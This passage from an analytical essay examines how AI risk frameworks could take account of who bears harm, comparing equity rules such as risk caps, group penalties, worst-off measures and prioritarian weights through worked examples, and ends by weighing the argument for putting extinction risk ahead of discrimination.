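In the extreme case, such as human extinction, either everyone dies or nobody does. Everyone faces the same risk, so risk equity makes no difference. If the event has probability *p*, the formula for two people reduces to (1 − *p*)*u*(0) + *p* × *u*(2), which no longer includes the score for a single death.

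The smaller the share of people a disaster kills, the more unequal individual risks can be. If an event with probability *p* kills a fraction *f* of the population, the average risk is *f* × *p*. Nobody's risk can exceed *p*, so the person in most danger faces at most 1/*f* times the average. This upper limit is about 1.1 times the average if the event kills nine people in ten, but 1,000 times if it kills one in a thousand. The average describes most people's risk well when nearly everyone would die, even if a few have bunkers, but it can be badly misleading for a disaster that kills a few thousand people in a large country.

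### Equal chances and equal outcomes

Sharing the hurricane money gives everyone the same chance of survival, but if the storm comes, the people in one city still die while those in the other survive. *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) therefore distinguishes the fairness of the process that leads to deaths from the fairness of the deaths themselves, and models both. Economists call these *ex ante* and *ex post* equity.

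Economists had already argued about the difference when discussing a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) explains that the theorem rests on two conditions. Society must judge risky options by their expected value, and it must prefer any option that gives every individual a better expectation. Harsanyi proved that a society that meets both conditions must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights, this sum is the utilitarian total, which is the same however it is distributed among people.

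Peter Diamond objected in 1967 with a case about a prize that only one of two people can have. In Fleurbaey's version, the prize is worth 4 units of well-being and the candidates are Ann and Bob:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the prize to Ann | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 4, Bob 0 |
| Let a coin decide | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 4 |

One person ends up with 4 and the other with 0, whether or not we toss a coin to decide who gets which. The total and the inequality are the same either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent, and so is anyone who cares only about equal outcomes. Diamond thought it better to toss the coin because Bob would then have a chance.

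The philosopher John Broome answered that having had a fair chance can count as part of Bob's well-being. If it does, the two rows no longer have the same total, and Harsanyi's theorem stands. But anyone who accepts this defence concedes much of what Diamond wanted, because they can no longer judge the decision only by who got the prize.

Fleurbaey finds faults in relying on either kind of equality alone. Suppose a change in the climate is equally likely to help the far north and south and ruin the tropics, or to do the reverse. Each region's well-being is 5 today and will become 9 if it wins or 1 if it loses, so its expected well-being is still 5. Under a rule based only on chances, the change does no harm, although it is certain to leave the world far more unequal. Such a rule also makes it unclear when to stop tossing the coin. Once it has landed for Ann, Bob has no chance left, which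 looks like a reason to toss it again. Defenders of equal chances reply that a rule can include the fact that Bob has already had his turn.

The usual formula for equal outcomes has a different fault. It gives extra weight to low levels of well-being, which leads to more cautious choices than the people affected would make themselves. Suppose everyone in a village wants to take a gamble that will leave them all richer or all poorer together. The formula may still rank the gamble below not taking it, even though no inequality can result.

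Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, shows how these aims come apart when the same number of people are expected to die. Three people eat a food that may be contaminated, and the expected number of deaths is one. The risk can take three forms. There may be a one-in-three chance that all of them die together. Or exactly one may die, with each equally likely to be the victim. Or one particular person, say the oldest, may be certain to die. An official with a single aim would rank these as follows:

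| Aim | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid catastrophe | Random victim and oldest person (tied) | All or nobody |
| Equalize chances | All or nobody and random victim (tied) | Oldest person |
| Equalize outcomes | All or nobody | Random victim and oldest person (tied) |
| Spare individuals a gamble | Oldest person | All or nobody and random victim (tied) |

An official who wants only to avoid catastrophe is indifferent between a death that could strike anyone and a death that is certain to strike the oldest. An official who wants only to equalize outcomes is also indifferent, and so would miss the main objection to the policy that harms only the minority, which is that people's chances of being harmed are unequal.

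Bovens doesn't think a concentrated risk is always worse. If base jumpers, who parachute from cliffs and buildings, died in the same numbers as city cyclists, a government could reasonably spend its money on protecting the cyclists, because the jumpers chose a much greater danger. The old and the poor have not chosen their risks in the same way, so an assessor needs to know why a risk is concentrated as well as who bears it.

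### What people prefer when asked

Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, tested Keeney's two preferences on members of the public. They asked whether it is better to lose one life for certain, without knowing whose, or to expose everyone in a group to an independent risk with the same expected number of deaths. With a group of 100, the second option has a 37% chance that nobody dies and a 26% chance that at least two people do. According to Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, 100 of the 118 participants chose the single certain death, which suggests catastrophe aversion. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people chose the second option.

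Neither result provides much evidence about fairness. If everyone is equally likely to be the one who dies, each person faces a 1% risk under both options, so the choice is only about the number of deaths.

Rheinberger and Treich collected 19 such results about risks to life. Thirteen point towards what they call catastrophe acceptance, a preference for the option with the wider spread of possible deaths. Three point towards catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In a survey about the London Underground, for example, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the single accident was worse. Participants in another study explained that they would hold officials accountable for a series of small accidents but saw a rare large one as bad luck.

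Some of the 13 results are better evidence that people care about fairness than that they accept catastrophes. Keller and Sarin described 100 islanders at risk from a fatal disease and a limited supply of serum. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses.

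Rheinberger and Treich count this as catastrophe acceptance because equal doses widen the spread of possible deaths, as Keeney's theorem predicts. But the standard deviation rises only from 2.96 to 3.00 deaths, and the average is ten under both plans. That difference seems too small to have swayed anyone for or against equal doses. Participants also said which options were fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly.

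The wording of a question can also reverse which option most people choose. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. When the options were worded as lives saved, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. In a later version that mentioned both deaths and lives saved, 43% chose the certain outcome.

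Rheinberger and Treich warn against generalizing from these surveys, which are hypothetical and put people in the unfamiliar position of deciding for a whole society. Most of the questions concern fewer than 1,000 deaths. In their table, only Cass Sunstein's study goes as high as 200 million, and he also found catastrophe acceptance. Of the three results that show aversion, one comes from a study of the risks of generating power, including nuclear accidents, and another from interviews with 22 senior French officials. Dread and professional responsibility may both make people more averse to catastrophe.

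Experiments with real stakes have to use money instead of lives. In *Managing social risks* (Rohde and Rohde, 2015), each participant chose how to divide risky payments among ten other people, and the choice didn't affect the participant's own pay. One option gave each of the ten a separate lottery for €10 or €5. Another gave €10 to five specific people and €5 to the rest. Most participants disliked unequal chances but tended to favour unequal outcomes, and they also favoured more risk to the group's total. People may feel differently about deaths than about a €5 difference in pay, but this pattern fits the survey results fairly well.

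These studies therefore show more consistent support for equal chances than for catastrophe aversion. Surveys can't settle which preference is right, but anyone who defends a catastrophe threshold by saying that the public wants one needs better evidence.

### A framework built on avoiding catastrophe

A safety framework can give catastrophe priority for other reasons. Fleurbaey suspects that the idea of avoiding catastrophe whatever it takes appeals to people because they worry that a disaster for one generation could endanger the next. An assessor can count that further harm in the estimate of severity without treating simultaneous deaths as worse in themselves. This reasoning suits frameworks concerned with human extinction or the collapse of societies. It gives much weaker support to California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident, because an incident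 of that size is unlikely to endanger the next generation. The threshold also excludes the same number of deaths spread across separate incidents, a distinction that most people in the London survey rejected.

A framework that scores only deaths also gives no reason to choose the fairer option when it would cause no more expected deaths than the alternative. Suppose a developer can either fully protect one of two hospital networks against a cyberattack or halve the risk to both, and an attack could hit only one of them. If the networks are the same size, the choice has the same structure as the hurricane problem, and the framework gives the developer no reason to share the protection. If the risks were independent, catastrophe aversion would even favour leaving one group in greater danger, although the islanders' case suggests that this can reduce the chance of mass deaths by only a tiny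 amount.

The developer could correct this by recording the risk to each network alongside the total, and choosing the option that protects the networks more evenly when the chances of catastrophe are equal or nearly equal. Rules that add a term for distribution go further by allowing a somewhat worse total for the sake of fairness. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide whether to penalize unequal chances, unequal outcomes or both. Either approach can keep the general definition of risk.

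## Ways to build distribution into a risk measure

Regulators, economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules for including distribution in a measure of risk. All of them start from how likely and how severe a harm is, but they combine the harm to different people in different ways.

Suppose 100,000 people depend on a public service and 5,000 of them belong to a group G. An agency has to choose between three AI systems whose mistakes each do one unit of harm. System A harms 1,000 people at random. System B harms 800 people in G and 200 others. System C harms 1,100 people at random.

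| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected victims in G | 50 | 800 | 55 |
| Expected victims outside G | 950 | 200 | 1,045 |
| Risk for a member of G | 1% | 16% | 1.1% |
| Risk for anyone else | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

By the plain sum of harm, A and B tie at 1,000 and C comes last at 1,100. Anyone who cares about distribution will put A first, because it has the same number of victims as B and spreads the risk evenly. B and C are harder to compare, because the choice depends on whether avoiding a 16% risk to G is worth 100 extra victims.

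### Reports and caps

A report by group lists the average risk *R*ⱼ in each group *j* alongside the plain sum, as in the table above. It should give these rates and not only the gap between them, because a gap of 15.8 percentage points could mean 16% against 0.2% or 60% against 44.2%.

A report doesn't choose between B and C, but a cap on individual risk can. The agency sets one limit for the total and another for each person:

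*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ ≤ *T*, and every *p*ᵢ ≤ *c*

Regulators of dangerous industries have used such pairs for decades. British safety guidance sets 1 in 10,000 per year as the highest risk of death that a hazardous plant should impose on a member of the public. The Netherlands uses a stricter standard for homes near such plants, 1 in a million per year, and separately considers the chance of an accident that kills many people.

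If the agency allows at most 1,200 victims and a risk of at most 5% for any one person, A and C pass and B fails. The agency doesn't have to name any group beforehand, but it must estimate individual risks. This is feasible for a refinery, because the danger depends largely on how far away a person lives. It is much harder for software that misjudges people with an unusual work history.

A cap also does nothing about unequal risks below it. A system that harmed 240 people in G and 760 others would pass, although members of G would face six times the risk of everyone else. Capping each system separately also does little to limit the combined risk. Someone exposed to ten systems, each with an independent 4% risk, has a 34% chance of being harmed at least once. The residents of Chester made the same complaint about assessing one plant at a time.

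### A penalty for harming a listed group

Beckers and colleagues sketch a rule that keeps the sum and adds a fixed penalty. The analyst first lists the groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. If *M* is the average harm in the whole population, then:

Score = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ, plus α if *R*ⱼ − *M* is greater than β for any listed group *j*

Let β be 0.05 and α be 200. Under B, the average harm is 0.16 in G and 0.01 overall, so the difference of 0.15 triggers the penalty. The scores are 1,000 for A, 1,200 for B and 1,100 for C, which puts B last. Choosing α = 200 means the agency would accept up to 200 more victims to avoid disproportionate harm.

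The list does not have to follow the categories in discrimination law. Beckers and colleagues give a racially integrated middle-class neighbourhood in the path of a new freeway as one example, and also suggest listing every set of at most five people.

The penalty is all or nothing. With 1,000 victims in total, there is no penalty if up to 300 are in G, and the full penalty applies if 301 or more are. If every available policy harms some listed group, the penalties cancel out and the agency is left comparing sums, as Beckers and colleagues acknowledge. A system that harmed 950 people in G and 40 others would then be preferred to B, with a score of 1,190 against 1,200, although it is worse for G.

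They also discuss a different adjustment from earlier work, which replaces each probability with a weight that reflects how people react to it. These weights exaggerate small probabilities and shrink large ones, which can favour concentrating harm. If the weights turn 0.2% into 0.5%, 1% into 2% and 16% into 18%, A scores 2,000 and B scores 1,375. Weights that describe people's reactions to risk are therefore a poor substitute for a rule about fairness.

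### The worst-off group

Another option is to score each system by its highest group risk, which gives 1% for A, 16% for B and 1.1% for C. *M2FGB* (Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2025) connects this rule to the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members.

Used alone, the rule leaves out the total. A system that harmed 15,000 people at random would beat B, because its highest group risk is 15%. Pereira and colleagues therefore combine the two:

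Score = (1 − λ) × *M* + λ × the largest *R*ⱼ

With λ = 0.1 and the results expressed per 100,000 people, A scores 1,000, B scores 2,500 and C scores 1,100. The system with 15,000 random victims scores 15,000 and ranks last, as most people would want.

A compromise is to average the risk over only the worst-off part of the population. The worst-off tenth under B consists of the 5,000 members of G and 5,000 other people, and its average risk is 8.1%. As the share grows to include everyone, the score falls to the plain average of 1%. Investors use the same calculation, called conditional value at risk or superquantile, to find the average loss in their worst cases.

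Focusing on the worst cases can make results worse for everyone else. In *Superquantiles at Work*, Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022) fitted two models to artificial data in which 80% of the points followed one pattern and 20% another. The model trained on the worst tenth of errors had a lower error at the 95th percentile than the other model (17.8 versus 24.0), but a higher average error (10.6 versus 7.2). They built the example so that one simple model could not fit both patterns, and a more flexible model might have avoided some of the increase in average error.

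### Fairness as a measure of group risks

These rules have a common structure, which *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) takes from finance. The paper treats the risk an AI system poses to each group as one of an investor's possible losses, and the group's share of the population as the probability of that loss. An investor who dislikes uncertainty wants a low average loss with little variation, just as a regulator who dislikes inequality wants a low average risk with little variation between groups. The regulator can therefore use formulas that mathematicians have already studied. According to *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2024), these formulas began as a way to work out how much money banks and insurers should keep in reserve, and spread from there to engineering and machine learning.

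The analogy is easier to accept if people imagine joining the population without knowing which group they will be in. System B is then a gamble with a 5% chance of landing in the group that faces a 16% risk. Rawls and Harsanyi both reasoned about justice this way but disagreed about what a person should choose. Williamson and Menon show that averaging over a worst-off share of the population connects the two answers. The result is Harsanyi's average when the share includes everyone, and it reflects only Rawls's worst-off group when the share is small enough.

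The general recipe is the average risk plus a charge for deviation. One version charges only for groups above the average. If *s*ⱼ is the share of the population in group *j*, then:

Score = *M* + κ × [*s*₁ × max(0, *R*₁ − *M*) + *s*₂ × max(0, *R*₂ − *M*) + …]

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the charge. With κ = 1, B scores 0.01 + 0.05 × (0.16 − 0.01) = 0.0175, or 1,750 per 100,000 people. G has 800 victims but would have 50 at the average rate, so the charge adds the excess of 750 to B's score. A and C have no excess and keep their scores of 1,000 and 1,100. B has the worst score for any κ above about 0.13.

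Williamson and Menon set out seven conditions for a fairness risk measure, and this version meets all of them if κ is above 0. Four of them matter most here:

- Raising a group's risk never improves the score.
- Unequal group risks always score worse than equal ones with the same average.
- If every group's risk doubles, the score doubles.
- The score depends on the groups' sizes and risks, whichever groups they are.

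Another condition, convexity, means that dividing people into smaller groups can't lower the risk score. If all 800 victims in G belonged to one half of it, listing the halves separately would raise B's score from 1,750 to 1,775. Williamson and Menon don't claim that every legitimate measure must meet all seven conditions.

The fourth condition is the most open to dispute. It means that B would get the same score whether G were a persecuted minority or 5,000 millionaires.

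### Later versions and their results

*Risk-averse Fair Multi-class Classification* (2025) applies the idea to systems that sort cases into more than two categories, and adds a penalty for risk above either the average or a chosen percentile. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) studies statistical guarantees for scores calculated from a limited sample. It treats the risk to the worst-off share as the highest average risk that any reweighting of the groups can produce, with a limit on each group's weight. If the limit is ten times a group's share of the population, G can count for up to half the total, which again gives 8.1% for B.

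Almen and Dentcheva (2025), in *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems*, reached a similar formula by studying systemic risk, the risk to a whole network of banks or other units. In their disaster-relief problem, each area calculates its own risk, and a central authority combines the results to decide where to send supplies. The areas share very little information with the authority, so the method might also suit hospitals that cannot share patient records.

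The most extensive tests come from Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*. They trained models on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, then compared the share of actual high earners the models identified in each of three racial groups. For an ordinary model, the share in the worst-served group was 74% of the share in the best-served group. Their method raised this ratio to 88%, with slightly better overall performance. The ratio still reached 87% when they deliberately recorded the wrong race for a fifth of the people in the training data.

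In a second, less favourable test, they trained models on Californians to predict who had public health insurance, and tested them on people from eight states, including California. With five racial groups, their method raised the average ratio from 75% to 82%. Overall performance improved in five states but fell in Texas, Florida and Georgia, where far fewer people had such insurance. Williamson and Menon had also found that accuracy fell as they gave more weight to the worst-served group. The loss in performance from making a model fairer therefore depends on the data and is sometimes zero.

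### Extra weight for people who are already worse off

Prioritarians, in moral philosophy, hold that a benefit or a loss matters more the worse off the person is. Their rule puts a weight on each person's risk:

Score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

The weights can come from a curve that flattens as well-being rises, such as a square root. A person whose well-being falls from 4 to 1 then loses 2 − 1 = 1, while someone who falls from 9 to 6 loses 3 − 2.45 = 0.55. The same three-unit loss counts nearly twice as much for the person who started with less. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues, 2018) similarly builds fairness measures for algorithms from economists' welfare formulas.

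If the members of G are poor and each harm to them counts double, A scores 1,050, C 1,155 and B 1,800. If they are rich and each harm to them counts half, B scores 600 and becomes the best system, ahead of A at 975. Prioritarian weights therefore suit a critic who objects that harm falls on people who already have little, while a critic who objects to any group bearing far more than its share will want one of the rules that compare groups.

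This table gives the scores per 100,000 people, with double weight for G in the last row:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Cap of 5% on individual risk | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty (β = 0.05, α = 200) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Worst-off group | 1,000 | 16,000 | 1,100 |
| Worst-off tenth of people | 1,000 | 8,105 | 1,100 |
| Average plus charge for groups above it (κ = 1) | 1,000 | 1,750 | 1,100 |
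| Prioritarian weights | 1,050 | 1,800 | 1,155 |

Every rule ranks B behind C, but the rules differ on how much worse B is. The penalty rule still ranks B ahead of a system with 1,300 random victims, while the charge for groups above the average does not. Mathematics can't settle which is right. None of the rules accounts for how many people suffer at once, so an agency that also wants to avoid catastrophes still faces the conflict with fairness that Keeney identified.

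### Who lists the groups

Every rule that compares groups needs a list of groups, and B's score depends on that list. If the list omits G, B scores 1,000 and ties with A again. If the agency records G as part of a broad category with 45,000 other people who face the ordinary risk, the charge for groups above the average falls from 750 to 395.

Someone has to draw up the list of groups without looking at who the victims were, because after the event the 1,000 victims of any system form a group with a 100% rate of harm. Treating each person as a separate group causes the same problem if the agency uses actual outcomes. A and B then both score 1,990, because the formula distinguishes only between victims and non-victims.

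Groups also overlap, and checking one characteristic at a time can hide a large inequality. In a population of 100,000 divided equally into young men, young women, old men and old women, suppose a system harms 500 young men, 500 old women and nobody else. Men and women have 500 victims each, and so do young and old people, so neither check shows any inequality. But young men and old women face a 2% risk, while young women and old men face none. The remedy is to list each combination as a separate group, as Dentcheva and Tian did with ten groups defined by sex and race.

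Combining characteristics quickly increases the number of groups, though, and shrinks each one. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups. Suppose 100,000 people fall into about 1,000 groups of 100, and A harms 1,000 people at random. Roughly 366 groups will have no victims, while others will have two, three or more. The penalty for groups above the average would then raise A's score to about 1,366, although A treats everyone alike. The worst-off-group rule is even more sensitive to chance. About 8% of the groups would have at least three victims, so their risk would look at least three times the average.

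Statistical tests can separate some of this noise from real inequality. Dentcheva and Tian point out that a ratio of 0.85 between two groups might be a serious problem in a sample of 10,000 people and mean nothing in a sample of 50. They propose a standard test of whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, with a correction for the number of tests. With this correction, the more groups an agency tests, the more evidence it needs about each, and it is least likely to have enough about the smallest minorities. An agency that finds no significant difference in a group of 50 has learned very little about whether the system is safe for that group.

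Some rules depend less on a list of groups. A cap works without one if the agency can estimate individual risks. Williamson and Menon show that their method can use a continuous measure such as income, so nobody has to set a poverty line. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) describes a method for protecting the worst-off group that needs people's sensitive characteristics during training but not when the model is in use. Each of these options reduces the number of choices about groups, but someone still has to decide which characteristics to record.

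### Rare events

The penalty rule handles rare harms poorly because β is an absolute difference. Suppose a system harms only ten people, eight of them in G. Members of G face a risk of 0.16%, and the average is 0.01%. The difference is far below five percentage points, so the rule adds no penalty, although a member of G is 76 times as likely to be harmed as someone outside G. Under the charge for groups above the average, the score is 17.5, compared with 10 for an even spread, which is the same ratio as before.

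*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) compares groups by the ratio of their risks, partly because a ratio stays meaningful for rare events. But the ratio doesn't show how many people were harmed, and it is undefined when one group's risk is zero.

Nobody can count victims by group for a catastrophe that has never happened, and people often can't agree on its probability. But an analyst can divide each group's risk into the probability *q* that the event happens and the harm to the group if it does. Epidemiologists may know a good deal about that harm.

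In the hypothetical pandemic, the fifth of the population who cannot reach a good hospital suffer 8,000 of the 16,000 deaths, 4,800 more than they would at the average death rate. The charge is therefore 30% of the total, whatever the value of *q*, because *q* multiplies both. A health ministry could use this percentage to compare two plans for distributing vaccine in the same pandemic, but not to compare the pandemic with a cyberattack, because that comparison depends on the probability of each.

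Sometimes even the harm to each group is a guess. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for setting priorities without probabilities or exact figures. People annotate reports of past AI incidents, and the method then uses only the order of severity of the harms, not how much worse one is than another. Its measure of concentration shows how far incidents cluster at a few levels of severity, not how harm is spread among people, so it cannot distinguish B from A. Past incidents are also a weak guide to unprecedented events. For these, the agency may have to present a range of assumptions about who would suffer and check whether its decision changes.

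### Equality by making people worse off

An agency could make B perfectly equal by raising everyone else's risk to 16%. This would harm 15,000 more people and help nobody. Philosophers call such a change levelling down, and many regard it as a serious objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common methods for making AI systems fair do something similar. They imagine a system that screens for future lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. To add figures, suppose it catches 70 of every 100 future cancers in Black patients and 90 of every 100 in white patients. The developers set it to treat doubtful cases among Black patients as high risk, which raises the rate for Black patients to 80 but causes more false alarms. Raising it further would cause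 more false alarms than the developers will accept. A method that requires equal rates can still close the gap by lowering the rate for white patients to 80. The system then misses ten more of every 100 cancers in white patients, and no Black patient benefits.

The method does this because it minimizes the accuracy lost in reaching equality. Both groups include doubtful cases, and changing those decisions reduces accuracy only slightly. Helping only the disadvantaged group would mean changing decisions about which the model is more confident, which would reduce accuracy more.

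Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code of two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In the results they display, the disadvantaged group did better and the advantaged group did worse. This shows how common the pattern is, but it is weaker evidence that the losses were pointless, because they may have helped make the gains possible. A study they cite is more troubling because it found that most fairness methods in computer vision made groups more equal by detecting fewer true cases in every group. Developers can easily miss this because fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, which is another reason to publish each group's rate.

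The objection is strongest where one person's good result takes nothing from anyone else, as in medicine. But when an employer has a fixed number of jobs, one group can gain only if another loses, and moving towards equality need not waste anything.

The levelling-down objection also applies to some repairs more than others. Under a rule that scores only the gap between groups, the 15,000 extra victims would improve the score. The penalty rule can reward levelling down near its threshold. Suppose a system harms 301 people in G and 699 others, for a score of 1,200. If it harmed 21 more people outside G, the average would rise just enough to remove the penalty, and the score would fall to 1,021. Adding a large enough multiple of the standard deviation of group risks to the average can also reward levelling down. If the agency adds five times the standard deviation, harming 100 more people outside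 G lowers B's score from 18,206 to 18,191.

Williamson and Menon's first condition above rules this out. Under the charge for groups above the average, 100 more victims outside G add 100 to the total and reduce the charge by only 5, so B's score rises from 1,750 to 1,845. Prioritarian weights also avoid this problem, because every additional harm raises the score. A cap avoids it too, because harming one person never brings another person's risk below the cap.

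Pereira and colleagues restate a theorem about "no unnecessary harm" that partly supports the worst-off-group rule. Under the theorem, the system with the lowest possible maximum risk leaves no group worse off than it would be under any available system that gives every group the same risk. Suppose one such equal system gives every group a risk of 10%. If the system selected by the rule gave any group more than 10%, its maximum risk would be higher than the equal system's, so the rule would not have selected it.

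Despite the theorem, the rule still misses some harms. B and its levelled-down version tie under the rule because the highest group risk is 16% in both. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* breaks such ties by also requiring that no group's risk could be lowered without raising another's. The mixture of average and maximum risk also breaks the tie here, because the extra victims raise the average.

Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a minimum standard for every group, such as requiring the screening system to catch at least 85% of cancers in each. This is close to a cap on group risk, and it directs effort to the group that falls short. The developers in the example would have to accept more false alarms or collect better data on Black patients.

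### What each repair changes

Each of these methods combines the probability and severity of harm with information about who would suffer it, so none requires a new general definition of risk.

| Repair | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Report by group | What the agency publishes |
| Cap on individual risk | The threshold |
| Penalty for listed groups | How to add up harm |
| Worst-off group or worst-off share | How to add up harm |
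| Average plus charge for groups above it | How to add up harm |
| Prioritarian weights | How much each person's harm counts |

Every repair except reporting by group changes the risk specification.

Williamson and Menon's proposal comes closest to changing the concept of risk. Even if the agency knew exactly which 1,000 people B would harm, with no uncertainty left, the formula would still add 750 for the inequality between groups. Someone who uses "risk" strictly could object that the 750 measures injustice, not risk. The agency could meet this objection by publishing 1,000 as the expected harm and 750 as a separate penalty for unfairness, and still make the same decision. Publishing both figures would also show how many extra victims the agency would accept for a more even spread of harm.

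When everyone faces the same risk, as with human extinction, the rules that compare groups give the same result as the plain sum. An agency could therefore adopt one of these rules to deal with a biased benefits system without changing its estimate of extinction risk.

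## Severity thresholds and the priority given to catastrophe

A fairer way of adding up harm makes no difference if the total is still below the threshold that requires action. In the benefits case, the minority had 30,000 of the 40,000 refusals but would have had only 4,000 at the average rate. The charge for groups above the average adds $10,000 for each of the 26,000 excess refusals, which raises the score from $400 million to $660 million. That is still below California's $1 billion threshold and far below OpenAI's, which is in the hundreds of billions.

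Dividing the refusals differently would not change this, because the excess is always smaller than the total. The charge can therefore never double the score, and even a doubled score of $800 million would be below the $1 billion threshold. Prioritarian weights have no such limit, but they would have to multiply the average victim's loss by 2.5 to reach $1 billion and by 500 to reach $200 billion. A cap on individual risk works better here because it is a separate threshold, so a 30% risk exceeds a 5% cap however few people face it.

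### Harm that builds up

Rules that count one incident at a time can also miss harm spread across many incidents. For example, an AI system's mistake at a chemical plant might kill 100 people at once. Another system that advises doctors across a country might make 10,000 separate errors over several years, each causing one patient to die five years early.

| | Plant accident | Medical errors |
|---|---|---|
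| Incidents | 1 | 10,000 |
| People who die early | 100 | 10,000 |
| Years of life lost per person | 40 | 5 |
| Total years of life lost | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| Most deaths in one incident | 100 | 1 |
| More than 50 deaths in one incident? | Yes | No |

The medical errors take more years of life in total if each patient loses more than about five months. A threshold of 50 deaths in one incident would exclude all of these errors, even if there were a million. If 8,000 of the patients belonged to one minority, the threshold would not capture that either.

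There are practical reasons to count single incidents. Investigators can usually find the cause of an explosion, but they can rarely prove that better advice would have saved a particular patient. A law that counted every death over many years would also cover ordinary products such as ladders and cars.

A regulator could instead count the deaths from one fault over a fixed period and compare them with what would have happened without the system. If doctors working alone would have made 12,000 such errors, the system has saved 2,000 people, but if they would have made 7,000, it has added 3,000 early deaths. The comparison needs records that nobody has a reason to keep under a single-incident rule.

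### The argument for putting catastrophe first

A defender of high thresholds can accept all this and still think that safety frameworks should concentrate on the worst outcomes. The argument goes like this:

1. Human extinction would end every other good, including any progress against discrimination.
2. The probability that AI will cause it is not negligible.
3. People have limited time, money and attention for reducing the risks of AI.
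4. Therefore, reducing the risk of extinction takes priority.

Silva attributes this way of thinking to the researchers Max Tegmark and Geoffrey Hinton and quotes a 2023 remark from each, but both quotations leave out something important.

Tegmark is an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI. He appeared in Democracy Now!'s June 2023 broadcast *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation* with Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which works against discriminatory AI. Petty described false arrests, surveillance of protesters and discrimination in medicine. A presenter then asked Tegmark about the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from such harms.

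Tegmark strongly supported what Petty had said and compared choosing between the two kinds of risk to giving up cancer prevention "because it distracts from stroke prevention". Tegmark then made the remark that Silva quotes, that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter", and in the next sentence appealed for people to work together on all of them.

In 2023, Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told CNN that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's Ethical AI group, were not as "existentially serious" as the danger of AI taking over. An interviewer later asked whether he stood by this, and Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) quotes his reply that the possibility of AI replacing humans as the most intelligent beings is "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva's quotation stops there, but Hinton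 went on to say that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently".

Silva is right that both of them rank extinction above discrimination. But neither of them suggested leaving discrimination alone.

Bostrom once put the priority more strongly, according to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), arguing that for utilitarians who want the largest total of well-being, minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule is for people pursuing the impartial good, so it does not settle what a government owes to particular citizens.

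### Do the premises hold?

The first premise is true of human goods, but something can be necessary for everything else without deserving all our effort. Students need to breathe, but schools don't spend their whole budgets on preventing suffocation. How much to spend on survival depends on how much that spending would reduce the danger.

*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that survival isn't all that matters for the distant future. In its example, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all times.

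Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we do. The subscript *b* stands for doing nothing and *x* for taking the action. The gain from the action is then:

Gain = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

The first part is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the change in how good survival would be. If the future is worth 100 without the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government makes things worse by 4 units overall, but someone following Maxipok would still choose it.

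Bostrom's rule works better if nearly all futures are either very good or close to worthless. He has suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would eventually approach the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care. It concludes that people who care about the long term should also try to improve the values, institutions and distribution of power that might become permanent this century. That could include some concerns about inequality, but only about lasting inequality.

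The second premise is harder to test. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio, who signed it, said in the broadcast with Tegmark that progress had been much faster than he expected. The signatures show that many experts took the danger seriously, but the statement didn't include an estimate of how likely extinction is.

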